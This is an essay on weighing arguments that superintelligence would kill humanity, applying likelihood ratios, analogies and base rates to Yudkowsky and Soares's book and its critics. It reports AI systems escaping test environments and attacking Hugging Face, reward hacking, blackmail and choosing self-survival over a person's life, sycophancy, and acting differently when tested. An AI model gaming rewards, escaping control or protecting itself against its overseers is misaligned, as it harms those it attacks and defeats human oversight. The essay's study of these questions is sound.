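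Barnett and colleagues object that evolution and training work at very different levels. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, directly adjusts all the network's numbers. Evolution is more like a programmer who designs a learning procedure and then leaves it to train a network without oversight, so it would not be surprising if the network had odd habits. Barnett and colleagues think human learning is a closer comparison, because it changes the connections in the brain itself. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

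One reply is that developers can control a network's numbers precisely without controlling its goals. They measure what the system does in training, and gradient descent then changes the numbers to improve that behaviour. Two networks can behave identically in training for different reasons, then behave differently when circumstances change. More precise adjustment brings the behaviour in training closer to what developers want, but it cannot distinguish between reasons that produce the same behaviour.

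The comparison with a child is also weaker than it looks. Children inherit social instincts that make them care what others think of them, and AI systems do not. Even with these instincts, children do not always absorb what their elders intended. Merchants in medieval Europe grew up among people who condemned interest, and some devised contracts to collect it under another name. But AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may pick up human motives without the instincts.

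Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that friendly behaviour is weak evidence of friendly goals, since developers train chatbots until they behave that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of anyone. A co-worker who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. People trust the co-worker mainly because they already know a lot about co-workers, including that they rarely poison anyone. Nobody knows as much about superintelligence, which is a reason to be less sure it would be friendly but is not evidence that it would be hostile.

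### Testing an analogy

An analogy supports a conclusion only if the cause of the result in the familiar case is also present in the new one, and no known difference would stop it from working. A reader can check this by writing down the result and its cause in the familiar case, looking for that cause in the new one, and asking whether each important difference weakens it. She should also test the strongest analogy that points to a different conclusion, because an author will naturally have chosen one that supports his own.

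Some analogies fail because there is no familiar case behind them. Critics suggest that AI might improve slowly enough for people to keep it under control. Yudkowsky and Soares respond with an analogy to dragons, which would roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues point out that there are no dragons, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. The analogy therefore illustrates Yudkowsky and Soares's claim without giving a reason to believe it.

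The analogy with evolution does better. Evolution selected creatures by their results, and the motives it produced matched those results only in the old environment. Training also selects by results, and a superintelligence would certainly face circumstances that its training did not include. Finer adjustment may weaken this cause of mismatch but does not remove it. The engineers' ability to intervene, which Kraus pointed out, may also weaken it.

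The analogy with evolution supports the claim that training can produce unintended goals, but it gives much less support to the claim that those goals would almost certainly be fatal. Evolution partly succeeded, since most people still want to eat and stay alive, and many of them love their children. If training were as imprecise as evolution, a superintelligence might still have some of the goals its developers wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares need a further argument, based on something other than human history, that partial success would not be enough.

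Compared with the mechanisms in older warnings, this one has moderate support for its parts and very little for its quantities. Researchers understand gradient descent well as a procedure, and they have seen trained systems pursue goals that nobody wanted. But nobody can calculate how far a system's goals will stray, or how far they could stray before people died, so there is nothing like a safety factor. Tests on existing AI systems count as tests in nearby conditions only if those systems resemble a superintelligence closely enough, which is disputed. Barnett and colleagues argue that AI systems will pass through a long middle range, in which they are about as hard to control as Microsoft and no more able to conquer the world. If so, the tests can move gradually closer to the dangerous case. As with nuclear winter, the answer for the most important step depends on which model a reader uses.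 A reader who thinks of evolution expects strange goals, while one who thinks of a child's upbringing expects familiar ones.

### When a useful model may be too complicated to study

It may be impossible to do much better by theory alone. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider the claim that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if pursued to the extreme. They call this a version of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They ask what a formal model would have to contain before anyone could use it to test the claim, and they leave open whether the claim is true.

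They give the example of a rocket that Alice has pointed straight at the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. To settle the argument, a model must at least include a moving Moon, the direction of the rocket and the length of the flight, though it need not be accurate in every respect. If the Moon stands still in the model, the rocket will hit it, and Alice will learn nothing about Bob's objection.

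The argument that AI would cause human extinction has more parts. People can't state exactly what they value, so the AI system will have a slightly wrong goal. Almost anything can serve as a resource for pursuing that goal, including the things people need to stay alive. Restrictions will not hold against a powerful enough system. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate this last part with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade someone to act for it, build a second robot, rub out the chalk, or find a way nobody had thought of.

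A useful model needs something that corresponds to each of these parts:

- People and harm must be made up of smaller things, as they are in reality. A model in which the AI simply chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm" assumes away the difficulty of saying what harm is.
- The AI must be able to take apart nearly everything in the model's world.
- Some outcomes must represent the extinction of humanity.
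- There must be at least one way round the restrictions, such as other agents to work through or the ability to make copies.

The model's designers must also have tried to represent reality. Chess, for example, is not an accurate model of medieval war. Finally, to prove a result, the model must be simple enough for experts to work out the AI's best strategies. Some kinds of poker are simple enough, but the real world is not, although it meets all the other conditions.

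Each condition makes a model more complicated, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model meeting all of them would be too complex for proofs. The alternative is to run experiments, but that might require building a dangerous AI. They conclude that extinction by AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods", whether or not the danger is real.

If they are right, a proof that AI is safe or deadly in some simple artificial world would be no more informative than Alice's stationary Moon. Critics could no longer count the lack of a convincing formal model against the warning, because nobody could produce one whether or not the danger is real. Its absence would be equally probable in both cases, so the likelihood ratio would be 1. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, would have to base their near-certainty on something other than a model of the process.

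"Invisible" is probably too strong a word, though. Kovarik and colleagues accept that people can still learn from experiments in a model that is too complicated for proofs. Climate modellers, for example, check their models against real weather and volcanic eruptions. Nobody has an equivalent check for superintelligence yet. Kovarik and colleagues also suggest dividing the question into smaller ones that simpler models could handle, such as whether an AI system can get round a particular kind of restriction. Researchers could make real progress that way, but ozone shows the limits of studying parts separately. Chemists understood many of the reactions well before 1985, but the models left out the cloud surfaces that brought them together.

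### From "if" to "then"

People may stop asking for evidence of a mechanism when that evidence is hard to get. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) accuses writers on the ethics of nanotechnology of doing this. They start with something that might be possible and move to a consequence that seems to need immediate attention. They argue, for instance, that if machines can assemble goods from molecules within 20 to 50 years, then we must prepare our economies for universal abundance. The conclusion treats a remote possibility as if it were already on its way. According to *Against nanoethics*, which discusses Nordmann's argument, the call for early ethical debate itself lends credence to futures that nobody has rigorously tested.

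Nordmann adds that people confuse what the laws of nature allow with what human beings can build. The 2025 book's argument from physics about silicon minds establishes only that the laws of nature allow them. Nordmann does accept some conditional warnings, such as "If current warming continues, the Netherlands will be under water." That warning makes people ask whether the warming will continue and whether they can stop it, and they can study both questions now.

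Readers are most likely to overlook the "if" in the 2025 book when they reach its demand for an immediate halt. Before accepting the urgency, a reader needs a probability that anyone will soon be able to build a superintelligence, even if she has to estimate it herself.

Nordmann also thinks that ethical concern is scarce and that people should not waste it on implausible futures. The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that a ban on speculation would leave science without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. A very unlikely outcome can still deserve preparation if it would be bad enough. In her view, the important question is how to protect what is most valuable, and debating whether a scenario is speculative distracts from it.

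Roache is right that an improbable danger can deserve attention, and Nordmann is right that attention does not make it any more probable. A reader can accept both points if she remembers how improbable the danger is while she considers it. The physicists who worried about a chain reaction in the atmosphere did roughly that. Bethe (1946) told the public that its concern was "very well taken" and that scientists had to examine the question in great detail, although he had long thought such a reaction very unlikely. Advanced Science News reports that the measurements prompted by this fear also helped astronomers understand how massive stars burn at the end of their lives.

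## Finding predictions that can be checked in advance

Researchers settled the dispute over the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole by measuring chlorine monoxide, because the rival theories predicted different amounts of it. A reader can look for a similar measurement in a book that warns of catastrophe. It should test a prediction about what people will see before the catastrophe, while they can still act on it.

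She first asks what the theory rules out. For example, a theory that AI systems get harder to control as they get more capable rules out a long series of systems that get more capable and easier to control. Next she asks what the best rival theory predicts in the same situation. The rival should be one that informed people hold, since almost any accident refutes the theory that nothing will ever go wrong. Then she looks for where the two theories' predictions differ. An observation that both theories predict can't help her choose between them, however alarming it is.

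### How far an observation should move a reader

The likelihood ratio measures how far two theories part over an observation:

likelihood ratio = P(observation | theory) ÷ P(observation | rival).

To use it, a reader turns her credence into odds and multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a reader gives a theory a credence of 10 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then sees something that is twice as probable under the theory as under its rival. Her new odds are 2 to 9, a credence of about 18 per cent, so she should take the theory more seriously but still think it is probably false. If the observation had been half as probable under the theory, her credence would have dropped to about 5 per cent. If every outcome were as probable under the theory as under its rival, her credence would stay at 10 per cent whatever happened.

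Three observations with a ratio of 2 would take her to 47 per cent and five would take her to 78, but only if they are independent. The general rule for two observations is

ratio for both = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first.

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, breaks out of a test. A month later another agent does the same, and developers had trained both on the same flawed tasks. Anyone who knew about the first escape and its cause would have expected the second under either theory, with a probability of perhaps 90 per cent under one and 80 per cent under the other. The likelihood ratio for the second escape is therefore only about 1.1. It raises her credence from 18 to 20 per cent, whereas an independent escape would have raised it to 31 per cent.

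Several real incidents may have a common cause of this kind. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues trained an early version of Anthropic's model Opus 4.8 on 80 tasks that Anthropic had flagged as faulty. Each task let a model collect the reward without doing the work as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. They left out the alignment training and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses, and by the end of training the model cheated in 40 per cent of its attempts. They then ran it in simulations of incidents from the summer of 2026. In one, based on a break-in at the company Hugging Face, the model escaped from its closed test environment in 11 per cent of runs.

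A reader would have to compare that figure with the rate for a model that never saw the faulty tasks, and Anthropic itself calls the setup pessimistic. Still, Qi and colleagues argue plausibly that prolonged exposure to such tasks can teach a model to carry out long harmful sequences of actions. If several companies train on similar tasks, a list of ten incidents may provide little more evidence than the first two or three. A reader learns more from a new incident when the maker, the training and the circumstances all differ from those of earlier ones.

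### Does the 2025 book predict anything?

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu say that it doesn't. They founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they begin their November 2025 essay by noting that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They would lose a lot if governments accepted the book's demand for a halt. That is a reason to check their claims, but Yudkowsky and Soares also have an interest, since they have a book to sell and an institute that campaigns on the danger.

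Barnett and two colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about AI alignment long before language models existed, but foresaw neither these models nor how easy it would be to make them friendly. The critics also say that whenever the evidence seemed to go against Yudkowsky and Soares, the pair claimed their theory had allowed for it all along. The critics conclude that the theory "only ever explains data after the fact". They don't ask for a hostile superintelligence as proof, which they admit would be unreasonable, but they think a theory about current training methods ought to predict something about current systems.

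Another complaint in their essay seems to conflict with the claim that the theory is untestable. They write that the theory would most naturally predict that people catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely if ever happens. If the theory predicts that, it is falsifiable, and the evidence so far counts against it. Barnett and colleagues could answer that the theory makes the prediction but Yudkowsky and Soares refuse to accept the result. That might be a fair criticism of how Yudkowsky and Soares defend their theory, but it would not make the theory untestable.

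A commenter who signs as S.K. reprinted the essay on LessWrong with replies between the paragraphs. One reply is that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model that tried would gain nothing. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay likewise argued that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. If they are right, the absence of plots is about equally probable whether or not the theory is true, so its ratio is close to 1. However, the more present behaviour the theory's defenders declare uninformative, the fewer early predictions they have left.

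Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence" when the models are friendly, yet they offer a list of misbehaviour as evidence for their theory. Treating the two differently can be legitimate. Developers train chatbots to be friendly, so friendliness is likely whether or not the theory is true. Suppose that in a certain kind of test, a model behaves with serious hostility 5 per cent of the time if the theory is true and 1 per cent of the time if it is false. A hostile result is then 5 times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false, and a friendly result is about 0.96 times as likely (0.95 ÷ 0.99). Each friendly result is only weak evidence against the theory, but about 40 independent ones cancel out a hostile one, so a list of only the hostile results leaves out evidence against the theory.

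Defenders can also reply that the charge of predicting nothing always depends on which rival theory is used for comparison. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos held that observations do not overthrow a theory until there is a better one to replace it, so scientists are always comparing at least two. Yudkowsky and Soares did make predictions that set them against people who doubted that AI would become a capable agent. In August 2025, they and four others wrote in *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject, that superintelligence would very likely pursue goals and that they would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025).

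Some well-known sceptics disagreed with Yudkowsky and Soares. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of doubting that AI would get much more intelligent each time a new GPT model has come out since 2019. Alexander is arguing against Pinker, so readers should check Pinker's original remarks. If anyone did hold that view, the capable agents of 2026 are strong evidence against it and in favour of Yudkowsky and Soares.

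The same agents don't help a reader choose between the view of Yudkowsky and Soares and that of Barnett and colleagues, who also expected AI to become powerful enough to resist control in some circumstances. The two sides disagree about which goals an AI system will have and whether developers can correct them by trial and error, so a reader needs to find an early prediction about those questions.

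### Alien drives or human ones

Barnett and colleagues found almost no research on real systems in the book's main chapter on goals. The closest is in the online appendix, where Yudkowsky and Soares list six lines of evidence that AI systems "steer in alien directions". They say the cases look just like what a theory of alien drives predicts, and unlike what we would see if AI were easy to make nice, as the companies' theory holds. Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on the list is recognisably human.

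Two of the six lines are about self-protection. In one, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and scheming, wrote self-spreading programs and left messages for itself. In the other, several companies' models chose to let a person die in order to survive, in a scenario Anthropic had invented. People have done such things throughout history, and language models learn from what people write. A third line is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. Reward hacking probably explains this better than imitation of students who cheat. It requires only that training rewarded the model for passing tests, so the model needs neither an alien drive nor a human one.

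The fourth is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, becoming wildly antisemitic and calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues point out that Hitler was a human being. S.K. replies that almost no ordinary person would turn into Hitler so easily because of a changed instruction, and that this instruction reportedly told Grok only not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported. The last two items are an update that made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic, and chatbots that drew users into delusion, psychosis and suicide. Flatterers and manipulators are common among people. S.K. thinks the better example of something alien is an obsession with spirals, not on the list, that appeared in GPT-4o and, S.K. says, in some Claude models.

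The two sides are arguing about three theories, and the list affects them differently. Suppose a reader begins with credences of 10 per cent in alien drives, 30 per cent in human drives and 60 per cent in the theory that AI is easy to make nice. She thinks a list like this was 80 per cent likely if either of the first two theories is true, and 20 per cent likely if the third is. By Bayes' rule, her credences become 18 per cent for alien drives, 55 per cent for human drives and 27 per cent for easy niceness. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the list supports their theory over the companies' theory, but most of the credence that easy niceness lost went to human drives, a rival they didn't mention.

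She might also think that 20 per cent is too low for the third theory. Millions of people use chatbots every day, so anyone who collects the worst episodes can fill a list even if AI is fairly easy to make nice. Barnett and colleagues emphasise how rare the episodes are. Evidence about how often they happen, and whether they are becoming more or less frequent, would separate the theories better than a list of examples. Yudkowsky and Soares also wrote their list after the episodes had happened, so it is hard to know whether the theory would have predicted them.

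An AI with human drives would not necessarily be safe. Another reader of the forum copy called it irrelevant whether AI drives are alien, because a superintelligent person with selfish aims would be dangerous too. Barnett and colleagues think that people who would accept superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to, should also accept AI systems that are morally like humans. S.K. objects that one brilliant person could not wipe out humanity and then run a civilisation alone, but AI systems could work together far more closely than people can. The argument for doom still applies if AI drives are human, but it is weaker. Developers can predict human drives better and some of those drives will be kind, so it is harder to be nearly certain that everyone will die.

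### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's cybersecurity skills. A swarm of agents that should have had no internet access got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* says Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July and OpenAI seems to have learned only days later that its own AI was involved. In its public account, OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot", according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026).

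METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 agents took part. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored, whereas the first accounts supposed that the agents were looking for the answers. According to MINT Research, the investigators had AI agents help analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. These agents repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and were overconfident, and some of the main findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. The numbers may therefore change, but the break-in is not in doubt, because the victim reported it before OpenAI did.

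Yudkowsky and Soares published *One Year Closer* with Duncan Sabien on 16 September 2026, the first anniversary of their book. They think the year brought the disaster nearer. They recount that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and first attacked other companies in July. They also cite an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cybersecurity tests. They describe this as a similar incident at Anthropic, in which the AI deceived people rather than hacking a company.

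Some of their language overstates what happened. They repeat the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of secret AI "civilizations", and say that agents investigated their own mortality and took self-sacrificial action. In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) endorses a protest by Anil Seth, who studies consciousness. Seth agrees that the agents did unexpectedly bad things and that companies must improve their testing, but he finds Patel's wording dangerously misleading. As with a fable, a reader can cross out "civilization" and keep the record of what the agents did.

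Yudkowsky and Soares deserve credit only for what they said beforehand. They can fairly claim the general theory that training for competence produces goals nobody chose. They cannot claim to have foreseen the timing, because the book gave no dates. They also should not get credit for the fact that Sable, the AI in their story, escapes from its makers too, since they would not have accepted blame if the story's details had been wrong. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, made a more specific version of their claim about unchosen goals.

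Astral Codex Ten contrasts this with a popular view at the time, that language models had removed the old danger. On that view, the models only imitate people, so one told to imitate a nice assistant will be nice. *AI 2027* argued that companies would soon add training in coding, hacking and similar tasks, which would give models goals based on success. Barnett and colleagues thought that reward hacking was among the most plausible future risks, but that developers could patch such faults as they found them.

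Others blame the test itself. *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* (Hanania, 2026) compares such incidents to crash tests on cars with the seatbelts and airbags removed. OpenAI had turned off some of the model's usual restraints for the test. In October, *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly, and that they followed a logical path to an outside server rather than "hacking".

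| Theory | What it leads one to expect of capable agents | How the July attack fits |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems imitate people and have no goals of their own | A system told to play a helpful assistant will keep to the part | Badly |
| Reward hacking is a real fault that developers can patch | Some cheating, but less of it with each generation | The cheating fits, but the scale is surprising |
| Weak safeguards are the main problem | Escapes when safeguards are missing, and few otherwise | Well, but it doesn't explain why the agents attacked anyone |
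| Training for success produces goals nobody chose | More ambitious cheating as ability grows | Well |

The attack is strong evidence for the last theory over the first, but much weaker evidence for it over the other two. If a reader thinks the attack had a probability of 60 per cent under the last theory and 40 per cent under the theory of patchable faults, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. That raises a credence of 10 per cent in the last theory to about 14 per cent. The crash-test comparison is also only partly right, because OpenAI meant the barrier between the agents and the internet to hold, and it failed.

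The attack is also slightly relevant to Kraus's suggestion that other AI systems might oppose a hostile one. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, says that the way the agents communicated and acted as a collective made him worry much more about people losing a conflict with machines. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, an AI company that competes with OpenAI. METR and Redwood found a less orderly collective, whose agents also got in each other's way and duplicated work. The agents also all belonged to one company, so the episode is weak evidence about how AI systems from different makers would treat each other.

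It has almost no bearing on the step from a hostile AI to extinction. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, complains that writers on extinction spend tens of thousands of words on how a superintelligence could become misaligned, but only a few vague paragraphs on how it would kill people. In his view, they treat the physical world like a computer to hack, although moving the materials for a machine civilisation across the globe takes a long time.

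Recht (2026), in *The Reverent in the Right*, objects more generally to treating a prediction that comes true as proof of the forecaster's special insight. He thinks some predictions fulfil themselves because nobody addresses the causes that critics diagnosed. Part of the prediction about agents was of this kind. Companies wanted agents that would succeed at long tasks and trained them to do so, which anyone who knew the companies' plans could have foreseen. Predicting that those agents would seek success in ways their makers did not intend was harder and deserves more credit.

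### A check of the record that events overtook

Readers should compare a book's theory with what has happened so far, as El Louadi (2025) did in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He divided the case for doom into an intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps improving itself, then superintelligence, then lethal misalignment. Writing on 30 November 2025, he reported that nobody had observed the phenomena these links required, and he found "exactly zero instances" of self-improvement. He also concluded that AI systems had no autonomous agency, that alignment problems were ordinary and tractable, and that superintelligence misalignment was hypothetical.

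His claim about agency held for less than eight months, until hundreds of agents carried out an attack that nobody had asked for, taking thousands of separate actions against targets no human chose. The attack is hard to describe without the word "autonomous", though it falls well short of a plan to take over the world. It also weakens his view that alignment problems are tractable faults, but doesn't refute it, because developers may still find ways to fix them. Breaking into a company's computers is not lethal misalignment, so the attack doesn't affect the last step in his chain. The "none observed" in his table for superintelligence misalignment was never informative, because nobody could have observed it before a superintelligence existed.

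Self-improvement is harder to assess. El Louadi required it to be sustained, open-ended and autonomous, and an AI that does part of the research under human direction doesn't meet that standard. But he also wrote that every major advance of 2023 to 2025 came from human researchers, and the question has since become how much AI contributes. In *AI #194*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz says that a METR report on how fast AI is accelerating AI research led many people to expect superintelligence sooner, though he thinks some of them overreacted. A reader should treat "exactly zero" as a statement about 2025.

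A reader could have noticed weaknesses in El Louadi's method at the time. One of his graphs shows steady progress with no sudden take-off, but the line shows expected performance, which he calculated from the growth in computing power using a scaling law. That law assumes that performance improves smoothly as computing power increases. The line would have been just as smooth if AI systems had begun to redesign themselves, so its likelihood ratio is 1. In another graph, annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fall from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rises sharply. But gains have to shrink as scores approach the maximum of 100 per cent.

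He also argued that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe. But the absence of an event counts against a theory only to the extent that the theory implied it should have happened by then. The mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed the idea in 1965, expected the explosion to start once a machine could design better machines than people can. No machine came close for nearly all of those sixty years, so Good's theory and his critics' views both predicted no explosion during that time.

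### Revising a theory and rescuing it

Authors will revise their theories after a year like 2026, and they should. Popper wanted them to decide in advance what would refute a theory. Lakatos thought this too strict, because scientists often keep a good theory through an apparent refutation and turn out to be right. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), he proposed judging a series of theories rather than a single one. Scientists in a research programme protect a hard core of ideas and change the assumptions around it when predictions fail. The programme is progressive if the changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if the changes only fit the theory to what people have already seen.

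In 1846, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off the path that Newton's theory predicted. He calculated where the planet should be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that spot. Mercury was also straying from its predicted path, and in 1859 he proposed another unknown planet, which others named Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades without success, and Einstein's theory eventually explained Mercury's path. The two proposals looked equally reasonable when Le Verrier made them, and both were fair because astronomers could use them to work out where to look. The Vulcan proposal would have become a mere rescue of Newton's theory only if his followers had kept moving the planet to places where nobody could see it.

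The core claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's programme is that a superintelligence whose goals nobody can choose will kill everyone. Yudkowsky once expected its values to go wrong when a hand-written program rewrote itself, but he now expects them to go wrong through training. Barnett and colleagues see this sort of change as a way to rescue the core claim. By Lakatos's standard, the change was partly progressive, because the new version implied that agents trained to succeed would pursue success in unintended ways, and some agents did so in 2026.

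The claim that AI systems behave well only because they can't yet win is closer to an attempt to rescue the theory, since it was made to explain the absence of plots. It can still be worth keeping if it predicts something new. S.K. thinks that the best current models can probably tell when someone is testing them. If they can, they should behave better in obvious tests than in well-disguised ones, and researchers can compare the two. If model after model showed no such difference, defenders would have to be less confident in the claim.

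The same standard applies to Barnett and colleagues. People have committed almost every possible offence, so if they call each new kind of AI misbehaviour human because a person once did it, the theory of human drives rules out nothing. They could make it a proper rival by naming in advance a behaviour that people never show and predicting that AI systems won't show it either.

An author can also revise a theory by weakening it without saying so. The book made its forecast with almost no hedging. A year later, in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares called everyone's death "the most likely outcome" of building a superintelligence. A probability of 55 per cent would justify that wording but not the book's. He may just have chosen milder words for a magazine essay. If he has changed his mind, he should say which evidence changed it, and readers who accepted the stronger claim should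 become less confident too.

Missed dates are a common reason for trusting a forecaster less, and a reader can calculate how much less. Zvi warns that if 2027 passes without upheaval, some people will declare everyone who thought it possible discredited. He compares this with the presidential election of 2016, when Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a real chance and others were 99 per cent sure of Hillary Clinton. Silver's final figure for Trump was about 30 per cent. If Clinton had won, the probability Silver gave that result divided by the probability the others gave it would have been 0.70 ÷ 0.99, or 0.71, which would have lowered trust in him only slightly relative to them. Because Trump won, the ratio was 0.30 ÷ 0.01, or 30, in Silver's favour. A miss lowers trust only slightly if the forecaster gave the event a modest probability, and the drop grows each time the same person moves the date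 and misses again.

In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) tried to prevent endless postponement by setting a date for reconsideration. He expected people in 2028 to say that the great change was still just around the corner, and proposed that they rethink their focus on doom if things then felt basically as they did in June 2025. He admitted that he couldn't define this condition precisely, so people will be able to argue either way about whether it was met. The date also tests only predictions of how soon superintelligence will arrive, and a late superintelligence could be as deadly as an early one.

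A better test would address the point on which the book and its critics disagree. Barnett and colleagues say that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and patched it. If that process works in general, each new generation should take fewer unauthorised actions, even in situations its developers never tested, as long as the safeguards stay the same. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory implies that patches will work in the situations developers have tested, but that problems will reappear in others as models become more capable. Evaluators could write the test situations now, keep them secret, and try every new model on them.

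## What the record of earlier warnings shows

People often respond to a new doomsday book by saying that earlier predictions of doom never came true. Ben Landau-Taylor makes a careful version of this argument in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026. He writes that since the First World War the public has expected civilisation to be destroyed by aerial bombing, radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, global warming and now AI. He says people give each catastrophe twenty or thirty years to arrive and then lose interest. He thinks readers should examine the latest warning on its technical merits, and does not claim that this history refutes it. But because he sees a huge appetite for such stories, he wants readers to insist on an argument with no missing steps.

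### Choosing which warnings to count

The argument relies on a base rate, which is how often claims in some group came true. That group is the reference class. To turn its record into a starting credence, a reader can use a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century:

credence = (claims that came true + 1) ÷ (all claims + 2).

The added numbers keep a short record from producing certainty. After three failures out of three, for example, the rule gives a 20 per cent chance of success next time instead of zero.

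A critic could put the 2025 book into any of the three classes in the table. The records are invented because nobody has made a complete count. The last column shows a reader's credence after seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20.

| Reference class | Invented record | Starting credence | Credence after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious prophecies of the end | 0 of 200 came true | 0.5% | 9% |
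| Bestselling books of warning | 1 of 10 came true | 17% | 80% |
| Warnings in scientific journals | 12 of 20 came true | 59% | 97% |

Defenders of a warning can also choose a reference class that favors their case. Yudkowsky and Soares could count encounters between a more capable species and a weaker one, most of which ended badly for the weaker species.

The best reference class contains cases that resemble the new one in whatever made the old claims true or false. Religious prophets offered no measurable mechanism, and Palladium itself describes their movements as only a loose match for modern warnings. High sales have little to do with whether a book is right. It matters much more whether researchers had confirmed parts of the mechanism, as chemists had for ozone by the late 1970s. If several classes seem equally suitable, a reader should work out the base rate for each and admit that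 the result is uncertain.

She also has to decide when a warning counts as having come true. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. The war began seven years later, and bombers destroyed much of London, Dresden and Tokyo, but civilisation survived. Landau-Taylor counts the warning as a failure, though he gives credit to those who foresaw the bombing of cities. He also lists pollution as a failed prophecy, but he explains that most wealthy countries forced industry to clean up in the 1970s, so it looks more like a warning people acted on than one that was wrong.

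### What a single failure can prove

In 2024 Scott Alexander responded on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, to a thread that recounted how people once feared coffee and suggested that fears about AI were equally foolish. He thought that this argument, taken literally, was no better than arguing that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. He then looked for a valid form of the argument by considering what people who use it might mean.

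People who cite failed warnings might mean that confident people can be wrong. One example proves that, but it refutes only those who claim complete certainty, and Alexander thinks few people do. Yudkowsky comes close with his figure of 99.5 per cent, so past overconfidence is a fair point to raise against him, but it gives someone whose estimate is 10 per cent no reason to lower it.

If the users are instead appealing to a rule of thumb that most panics come to nothing, they need to show that false panics are more common than ignored dangers. Alexander thinks nobody has shown this. People also have a long record of ignoring real dangers. Tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin all did great harm before enough people worried about them.

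Finally, the coffee scare might be evidence about warnings in general, but its strength depends on how the speaker found it. Suppose one theory is that 90 per cent of warnings are false, and another is that 50 per cent are. A warning drawn at random is 1.8 times as likely to be false under the first theory as under the second. But someone who looks for a false warning will find one under either theory, so his example favours neither.

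Alexander admits that people who worry about AI argue the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often recalls that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That story is no better as evidence that superintelligence is possible than the coffee scare is as evidence that AI is safe.

Alexander also points out that some prophecies of mass death came true, and names the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten relayed the objection that nobody had predicted these far enough in advance. The objection is fair for the Black Death and AIDS, but Baldwin's generation feared another great war years before it began.

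### The famines of *The Population Bomb*

The best-known failed warning is *The Population Bomb* (1968), which the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote with his wife Anne. Its prologue declared that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". It predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs", and that nothing could prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate. This forecast was easy to check because it named an outcome and a decade and made the author's confidence clear.

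Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction that the world death rate would rise was wrong. The rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, according to Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026). The magazine is hostile to Ehrlich, and its figures cover more than half a century, but the rate had already fallen by 1980. Millions of people did die in famines after 1968. *The Real Population Bomb*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, acknowledges those deaths but says none of the famines occurred because world food production fell behind population. Food production per person rose by more than a quarter over the following forty years.

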